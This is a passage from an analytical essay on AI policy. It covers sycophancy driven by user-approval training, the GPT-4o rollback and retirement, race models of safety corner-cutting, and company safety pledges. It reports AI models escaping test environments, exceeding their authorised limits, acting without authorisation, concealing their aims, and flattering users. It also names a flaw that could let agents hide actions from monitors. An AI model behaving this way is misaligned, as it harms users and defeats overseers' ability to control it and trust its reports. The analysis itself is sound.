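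Working together could still disappoint both sides. A law against chatbots that encourage self-harm would protect children, but it might do nothing about an AI system that could escape its developer's control. Parents who campaigned for the law could fairly feel used if they then found that its sponsors saw their children mainly as a way to interest the public in the risk of human extinction.

### How present harms can raise existential risk

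Work on long-term risk and work on present harms benefit each other most when the same measure reduces both. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that most work relevant to preventing extinction is also relevant to smaller problems of safety and ethics. Krakovna gives the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI system. Researchers could use it to find out why a program rejects certain job applicants, or whether a much more capable system is concealing its aims.

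Audits and incident reports can also address both present harms and long-term risks. An auditor with a legal right to examine a model can test whether it is racially biased and whether it will help someone make a weapon. A public register of accidents could include a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself and a program that did not stop when ordered to. In 2023, critics accused the Future of Life Institute of ignoring present harms. In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

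Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) suggest in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that present harms can make an existential catastrophe more likely. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with, but would not itself destroy humanity's prospects. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead them to develop and use worse weapons.

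Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI affects the balance of power in ways that could have this effect. Governments that believe they are in an AI race may cooperate less, skimp on safety and build autonomous weapons. Large companies can also become hard for governments to control. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens and could help a tyranny become permanent.

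None of these steps requires a superintelligence, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer them as a hypothesis and don't estimate how large the effects are. Even small effects could matter. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion of AI safety spending would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. If the total existential risk is 1 per cent, a present harm that raised it to 1.001 per cent would cancel that benefit.

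The same reasoning can work against the critics of existential risk. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday makes countries race to develop AI. If so, warnings about extinction might themselves increase the risk. There is little evidence for this, but people who issue such warnings have a strong reason to investigate it.

Justifying concern about present harms by their effect on existential risk is also an awkward way to defend people whom AI is harming now. A defendant who gets a longer sentence because of a biased score has been wronged whether or not the score makes extinction more likely, and it probably doesn't. If that justification were required, surveillance might be a high priority, but the defendant's case would be given the lowest.

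### What the two concerns compete for

Krakovna considered whether the two kinds of work compete for media attention, funding or talent. She thought they really competed only for media attention, and was happy for her own side to lose that competition. She wrote that most articles about superintelligence were alarmist, and that she would have liked journalists to stop writing about it and cover the safety and ethics of existing systems instead.

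She compared funding to two growing pies that hardly overlap. Donors who were mainly interested in advanced AI would not otherwise have paid for work on bias, so their grants took nothing from it. This was a good argument about private donors in 2018, but it is less convincing about a company with a single safety budget or a government with one agency for all of AI's dangers. She also argued that the field of advanced AI safety was still too small to drain researchers from elsewhere, and that it attracted different people anyway. The first point becomes weaker as the field grows. The second is probably still true of many people, but someone who studies interpretability could easily work on either problem.

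The definition of "AI safety" can also affect who gets funding. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if the term covered only future catastrophes, projects on present harms would automatically lose priority, however much good they did, unless someone could show that they also made a catastrophe less likely. Governments seeking advice on safety would leave out experts on present harms. According to the paper, excluding them would also hinder efforts to prevent catastrophes, because people who study how institutions use technology may notice dangers that engineers miss.

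A broad definition would include those experts but would not give an agency more staff. Suppose a government employs ten auditors and would need all of them for a year to check whether new models could help someone build a biological weapon. Nobody would then examine the software that decides who receives disability benefits. Someone who thinks the chance of such a weapon is negligible will call the year's work a distraction, while someone who accepts the experts' figure of 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks may say the same about auditing the benefits software. They disagree about how dangerous the models are, and evidence about newspaper coverage or charitable grants won't settle that.

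## What happens when AI systems are trained to please today's users?

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. It can come from ordinary training on what people say they like, without anyone at the company intending it. Audits can miss it because the people it harms often like it. A defendant who receives a biased score has good reason to protest, but a user whose chatbot praises a terrible business plan may give the chatbot a high rating.

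### How approval becomes a training signal

A chatbot starts as a base model that predicts text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

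Human judgement is a common source of these scores. People can't read every answer a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second program, called a reward model, to predict their verdicts. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers adjust it until its scores fit the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

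1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB)).

The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and about 73 per cent if A is one point ahead. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users in a similar way.

User ratings are a flawed measure because people rate an answer before they know how well it served them. Suppose 100 people ask whether to put their savings into a new business, and 40 of the plans are good. A candid chatbot encourages those 40 people and warns the other 60. If nine in ten people give encouragement a thumbs-up and half give a warning one, the candid chatbot gets 66 thumbs-up, while a flattering chatbot that encourages everyone gets 90.

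If half the people who are warned drop their plans, 30 of the candid chatbot's users lose their savings, compared with 60 of the flattering chatbot's users. If users rated the advice a year later, and approved only if things had turned out well for them, 70 would approve of the candid chatbot's advice and 40 of the flattering chatbot's.

Developers can limit the damage by combining approval with other signals, but the result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose the candid chatbot scores 0.80 on accuracy and the flattering one scores 0.60. If user approval makes up a fifth of the total score, the candid chatbot wins by 0.77 to 0.66. If approval makes up half, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.73.

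### The update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI tested a handful of its many candidate versions on some users. They liked the answers of a version called HH best and were more likely to return to it daily.

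The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI says its testers felt something was slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, good results with users outweighed the doubts. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

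OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd praise, and one who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" was told the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later explained that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

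The rollback did not end the problem. Sam Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the version OpenAI restored was one of those updates. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The parents of a California teenager who died by suicide have sued OpenAI. According to their investigation, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged the teenager from telling his family. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have had crises anyway, so these cases can't show how many it caused. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.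 That figure doesn't establish a cause either, but it shows how many people a small change in tone could affect.

In April, OpenAI gave its users the version they preferred, but that didn't necessarily respect all their wishes. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound wants a true answer as well as a pleasant one. If they can't yet tell whether the answer is true, their thumbs-up is little evidence that it is. OpenAI also didn't announce the update in advance, so users had no warning that they should discount the praise.

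### Withdrawal, return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions, and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Users began protesting within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many protesters, including one who wrote "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," also objected to losing the choice of model.

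The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most users thought. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,400 posts from the movement by theme. Nearly 10 per cent were mainly about users' rights and AI governance, while about 30 per cent were about experiences with the model or trust in OpenAI. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) uses research on AI companions to interpret the protest as grief rather than a reasoned judgement about lost capability. That interpretation fits many of the posts, but a designer whose methods stop working overnight has a reasonable complaint even if she is also upset.

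Three days after the launch, Altman said GPT-4o would return and admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake (quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). Within about a week, every paying user could choose GPT-4o again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

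OpenAI owed people who relied on GPT-4o time to adjust, but not permanent access. If the company thought the model was dangerous for some users, it had good reason to move them off it quickly, but then it was odd to restore the model for anyone who paid. OpenAI could have made a safer model the default and kept GPT-4o available for a few months to adults who understood its faults. That would have met most of the work-related complaints, but it would have been less suitable for people in the middle of a delusion, who might be the most determined to keep the old model.

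OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates demand if it includes free users, who had not regained access to the model. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it.

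The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of plenty of notice. OpenAI gave 15 days, which is very little for someone who has built a business around a product. OpenAI could answer that everyone had known since August that the model might go, but the promise surely meant notice of the actual date. Platformer had argued for at least several months' notice, except where there was a risk of catastrophic harm.

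### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers with human judges, using 11,587 prompts of three kinds. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. The models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

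These rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For the harmful statements, the typical model gave about 1,430 such answers to 6,560 prompts, so it clearly endorsed only around a tenth of the harmful acts, which is still far too many.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed in a dispute, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot.

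| Measure | Effect of flattery in the imagined disputes | Effect in the live chats |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

In the live chats, people still rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. When the researchers told some participants in the imagined disputes that a human had written the reply, flattery had about the same effect on their judgement. Labelling replies "written by AI" would therefore probably not protect users.

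Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford Report (2026) that users know models flatter them. He said they don't notice that flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic (also reported in Fortune, 2026). Participants rated flattering and critical replies as about equally objective, so a warning about flattery may do little for someone who thinks the particular answer they received is fair.

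The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who became more confident may have been right, and criticising them would have been bad advice. The imagined disputes give better evidence of harm, because other people had already judged those users to be in the wrong, but the results only measure what people say they would do after reading one reply.

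There is less evidence about what happens over weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used GPT-4o for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants were supposed to chat for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.3 minutes.

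Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but participants also socialised slightly less. The study had no group that avoided chatbots, so either change might have been due to something else, such as the season. People who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. However, nobody assigned them to use it more, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot.

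In the randomised comparison of voices, people with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 for text. Yet for the same amount of use, they ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on it, so a more engaging design is not necessarily worse for users. OpenAI's spokesperson has defended paying attention to whether users return, saying it shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is partly right, since people also return to a good doctor. But return rates can't distinguish usefulness from flattery, and HH did well on return rates.

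### The user's future and everyone else's

When flattery leads a user to lose her savings, the same person enjoys the praise and suffers the loss. Adults are often free to make such trades, so a company should be reluctant to overrule a user who knowingly asks for encouragement and nothing else. The company has a much weaker excuse for flattering a user who asked for an honest opinion.

A user's consent matters less when somebody else is harmed. Cheng and colleagues found that 75 per cent of people who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault in a message to the other person, compared with 50 per cent of those who had not. The friend who gets no apology may never have used a chatbot. Users' wishes can conflict with society's long-run safety in the same way, on a far larger scale. Someone who asks for help making a virus more infectious will probably rate a refusal badly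 and a useful answer well, but the people who might die as a result, including those not yet born, do not rate the answer.

Developers therefore use separate safety checks for requests of this kind. In April 2025, the checks that could block an OpenAI release mainly covered harm that malicious users might do with the model. The company later promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release too, even when users liked the new version.

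Solving one conflict won't necessarily solve the other. A chatbot could be candid about its user's business plan and still help him build a weapon. But both conflicts may get worse because training can reward the appearance of good behaviour. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers. An evaluator who can't tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound will reward both. If developers some day ask a much more capable system to check whether its successor is safe, a false but reassuring report might score as well as an accurate one.

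The evidence for the first part of this argument is good. OpenAI attributes some of the shift towards agreement to user feedback, and Cheng's participants gave higher ratings to answers that impaired their judgement. The evidence that the same process will lead capable systems to deceive their developers about serious dangers is much weaker. Neither source includes a test of this, and praising a user's café is very different from concealing a dangerous aim. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but only after users had noticed and mocked it. This offers limited reassurance, because users would not mock a fault that looked like competent work.

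Users' attachment to a model is another link. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its withdrawal. In August 2025, a protest helped bring back GPT-4o, which had known faults, in three days. OpenAI eventually retired the model, so users' attachment only delayed its retirement. But a six-month delay could matter a great deal if a future model had a flaw that endangered everyone.

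### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI already had a rule against flattery when it released the April update. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, told the assistant not to "just say 'yes' to everything" (quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy*, 2026) and allowed it to push back politely when a request ran counter to the user's best interests. The rule failed because OpenAI's reward signals favoured agreement and no test before release checked for flattery.

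OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that the company's models should work out what users are trying to achieve and give critical feedback, and that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant and supports users' ties to other people. The document also acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully follow it.

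Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is, and that reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. By that standard, Claude may write code for a programmer who doesn't want to learn to write it herself, but it should not encourage a lonely user to depend only on Claude.

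OpenAI's rules give more weight to what users choose, while Anthropic's give more weight to what users would choose on reflection. Anthropic's standard fits long-term interests better, but somebody has to guess what a user would endorse, and the guess may be condescending. Many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back had thought about it carefully and still wanted it. Good rules also don't guarantee good behaviour, since models from both companies were among the 11 that Cheng and colleagues tested.

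A company's other goals can also conflict with its rules. In October 2025, the same month the Model Spec was revised, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

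## Does competition lead developers to neglect long-run safety?

A developer that would gladly spend another year on safety may still release a model early because it expects a rival to do so. It has an incentive to release early both because it may lose a great deal by coming second and because it would bear very little of the damage from a catastrophe.

### Who would bear the loss

Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion could earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model three months early, but doing so would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. The owners' expected loss is 0.1 per cent of the company's value, or $2 billion. The owners and staff could also die, which adds $1 billion to the expected loss if there are 100,000 of them and each life is valued at $10 million. For them, releasing early still comes out $17 billion ahead of waiting. For the 340 million people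 in the United States, at the same value per life, the expected loss is $3.4 trillion. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

Living people can make a company bear some of the consequences of harming them. Customers can leave, victims can sue and voters can demand laws. People not yet born can do none of these things, and they never will if a catastrophe prevents their births.

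Lawsuits also work badly against very large disasters. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic that killed a million people, and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the developer would owe $10 trillion. A company worth $2 trillion could pay at most a fifth of that. Insurance might not cover the rest. When Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026, it warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

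Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is mostly a fault of the rules, which require a prospectus to protect people who buy shares but no similar document for the people who will live with the product.

Safety can also attract customers. Anthropic courts businesses by stressing its caution, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives it a good reason to prevent faults that customers notice. But if one bank pays more for a model from a developer that guards against extinction, another bank that buys from a careless developer gets the same protection for free.

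### A race between two firms

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which developers risk a disaster that would harm them too. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

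A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the team's hostility toward its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two firms, μ and e both equal 1, and neither firm knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, there is no disaster and each has a 50 per cent chance of success. If one cuts its safety to 90 per cent, its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5 per cent and its chance of success to about 54 per cent. The other firm has the same reason to cut, and they stop only when both have reached 50 per cent safety.

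From there, cutting one more point would raise a firm's chance of winning by about one point. Since only half of its wins are successes, this would raise its chance of success by about half a point. But the firm already wins half the time, and each of those wins would become one point more likely to end in disaster, which would lower its chance of success by half a point. Neither firm can now do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The risk of disaster is 50 per cent, and each firm's chance of success is 25 per cent, half of what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

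In general, when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, they choose a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if this value is 1 or more. The risk therefore grows with the number of teams (n) and their hostility (e). It also depends on what the teams know about capability, as the next table shows for μ = 1.

| Firms | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any firm's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
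|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a firm that finds out it is weak will take more risks to stay in the race. A firm that knows its lead is narrow can't be very careful either without losing that lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second firm can overtake only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. This is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value to it of letting the leader win, where e is the level of hostility between the firms. The leader therefore keeps its lead only if its safety is at most Δ/e. At full hostility (e = 1), a lead of 0.5 allows 50 per cent safety, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 10 per cent.

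The risk falls when skill matters more relative to corner-cutting. If μ is 2 instead of 1, the three figures for two fully hostile firms drop to 0, 33 and 42 per cent. When skill matters a great deal and each firm knows only its own skill level, adding firms can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak firm that cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams in a hostile race might do better to keep their progress secret, though they acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it does not support hiding the results of safety tests.

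These percentages are not forecasts. The model's only downside to taking precautions is that a firm falls behind in the race, and it leaves out the patients who may die because of a real delay. It therefore can't show that the industry as a whole is moving too fast, but it does show that competing firms may take fewer precautions than they would all prefer.

The model also has a finishing line, which real developers may never reach. Writing in Mint, the economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, expects the first company to build a self-improving AI to gain only a month or two before others catch up. If he is right, no single release is worth an enormous gamble, but companies are also under constant pressure to compete.

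Rajan also suggests that the heads of the leading companies don't trust one another with so much power, and that each thinks only he can handle it well. In the model, this distrust corresponds to a high value of e. The value also depends on whose interests count. Losing to a rival might ruin a company almost as thoroughly as a catastrophe would, but its employees would survive the loss and not the catastrophe. They therefore have good reason to be less hostile to rivals than the company's financial interests alone would imply.

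### The 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This was a rare promise to commit a scarce resource to a risk that customers had not yet complained about.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to the promised 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

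The promise was vague about timing, so OpenAI might have said that most of the computing power was still to come. But the promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023, it owed the team 20 units, or five a year over four years. If its total then tripled in a year, those five units would have been less than 2 per cent of the total. According to the reports, the company failed to provide even that. Unnamed former colleagues may have had grievances, but Leike made much the same complaint under his own name.

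### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic went further than OpenAI by promising to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed the promise on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says the new policy contains non-binding safety goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, review by outside experts. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it both led the race and saw a material risk of catastrophe.

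Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors that month, but its openly stated concern about competitors is enough to explain its decision. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In his view, if Anthropic alone paused, less careful companies would take the lead and the world would be no safer. Memorandum calls this reasoning coherent, but adds that everyone in every arms race has said the same.

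The two-firm example gives some support to each side. Kaplan argues that if one firm promises complete safety and keeps its word while its rival stays at 50 per cent safety, the careful firm wins only one race in eight, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 per cent.

But a rival that believed the promise would not need to cut its own safety so far. Its best choice would be a safety level of about 82 per cent, and the risk of disaster would fall to 12 per cent. The careful firm would then win a third of the races, all without disaster, which is better for it than its earlier 25 per cent chance of success. Armstrong and colleagues didn't consider this case, because their teams all choose at the same time.

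Kaplan's argument is stronger when a company has many rivals, as Anthropic does, because if one stopped, the others would still race one another. Even so, the condition that Anthropic must be in the lead before it stops is a poor substitute for the old promise. When the lead changes every few months, each company can usually point to another that ought to stop first.

The new policy does put a check on the excuse that rivals create the same dangers anyway. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the chief executive and another senior officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable, but the board and an independent trust must also approve their case if it relies heavily on this claim.

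Outside graders rated the industry's safety work poorly even before the change. The July 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the pause letter, gave its highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute grades strictly, but its grades at least show that the companies were weakest on the danger that matters most to future people and least to present customers.

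*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* mentions another grade, which an outside assessor cut to 1.7 in October 2025. Anthropic's value has since risen by more than $900 billion, so investors don't seem to mind the cut.

### Revenue and the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was soon worth more than $2 trillion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). At that rate, investors were paying about 30 times annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expect sales to keep growing very quickly.

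Anthropic also has large computing costs, many of which are fixed, while it charges customers mainly for what they use (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). One agreement, for computing power from SpaceX, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). That is more than half of what Anthropic earned per month in the third quarter. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

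Sharma proposes that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve any launch. For Anthropic, 90 days of the SpaceX agreement would cost a little over $9 billion. The company had $131 billion on hand before it sold any shares to the public, by Mowshowitz's count, and its existing models would keep earning money during the delay, so it could afford to wait. Losing customers and reputation to rivals would hurt it more than the expense, and Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to them unless it builds AI that improves itself.

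Shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to hurry. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that its seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain matters and that the independent trust can elect most of the board. The founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens any purely selfish reason to hurry. These protections are better than those of an ordinary listed company.

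But these arrangements protect the company's freedom to be careful without requiring it to be careful. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they hold a tenth of the relevant voting shares for at least a year, and people who own no shares cannot sue to enforce them. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, says the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit becomes costly (La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). She wonders whether competition from Chinese models with fewer safeguards will lead American companies to weaken their own.

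### Why the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer of 2026, so competition does not always override safety. In August, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Part of the pause lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After incidents of its own, Anthropic suspended its external cybersecurity evaluations that month and some of its riskier training for several weeks.

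OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, after strengthening its security (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to press reports, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

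Concern for the long run may have influenced these decisions, but it does not explain their timing. The companies had been warning about uncontrollable AI for years, and they paused only after their own systems got out of control. OpenAI restarted training after fixing the security weaknesses it had found, without knowing how to align a superintelligence. Eleven days is also about 2 per cent of the 1.3-year pause in Bostrom's example.

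Concerns about liability and reputation fit the timing better. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or complain to a regulator. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. A company may therefore pause to protect itself even if it doesn't care about future generations.

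We can't tell these motives apart, because an incident gives a company all of them at once. It makes the long-run danger more believable, creates victims who can sue, and frightens the public. The pauses show that companies will accept delays when a danger has become visible and living people can hold them responsible, but not that a company would stop for a danger that had harmed nobody yet while its rivals carried on.

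The shelved release comes closest to showing concern for long-run safety. OpenAI seems to have acted on internal tests and given up a product it could have sold, which is evidence against the view that revenue always comes first. But customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so concern for present users would be enough to explain the decision.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies and left Anthropic before his stock options vested, wrote in September that the companies were "gambling with our lives" (Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). He gave up money to say so, which makes him more credible than a commentator with nothing to lose, but he could still be wrong about the risk.

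The repairs may not have been complete. In October, the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the testers had not checked the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

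### Learning from use

Some advocates of faster development think that companies competing for today's users also help protect later ones, because rapid release makes AI safer in the long run. They argue that aircraft, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became much safer because people used them on a large scale. Engineers and doctors saw what went wrong under real conditions and improved the next version. On this view, halting flights for decades to think would not have made flying safe, and laboratory tests alone would have missed many of the problems.

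The record of language models partly supports these advocates. Successive models have become better at following instructions, and OpenAI learned how badly its tests had missed flattery only when the public began using the April 2025 update. The advocates would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but they doubt that a pause would reduce the risk much.

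However, the aviation industry could learn from crashes because each one left investigators, manufacturers and future passengers alive. Suppose a technology goes through 20 versions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault. If each fault kills 100 people before engineers repair it, we should expect about 100 deaths in all and a much safer product at the end. But if any such fault would kill everyone, the chance that everyone dies by the 20th version is 64 per cent.

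Most faults in AI systems are of the first kind, and learning from use is an excellent way to deal with them. It works for the second kind only if weaker systems show the same fault first, as the incidents of 2026 suggest they sometimes do, and if people can detect it. Anthropic says in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

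Competition also shortens the time developers have to learn from each model. If a company needs six months of use to find and fix a fault but releases a new model every two months, it will release two or three more before the fix is ready. The problem gets worse when models help to build their successors. Anthropic warns that such models could pass on flaws that are difficult to detect or remedy, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them.

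Developers don't always need to sell a model to learn from it. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed trouble with models it had not released. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. Experience with a working system was essential, as advocates of speed say, but OpenAI got that experience without releasing the model. Public use can reveal problems that such tests miss, because hundreds of millions of people will try things no tester would think of. When a fault could do irreversible harm, that is also a reason to keep the model from the public until the tests have gone well.

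## Can AI policy serve present and future people together?

Releasing a model only after it passes its tests makes today's users wait a few months but may protect people for centuries. Governments can require every company to do this. But governments answer to voters, and future generations can't vote on the AI laws passed now.

### Who speaks for people who cannot vote

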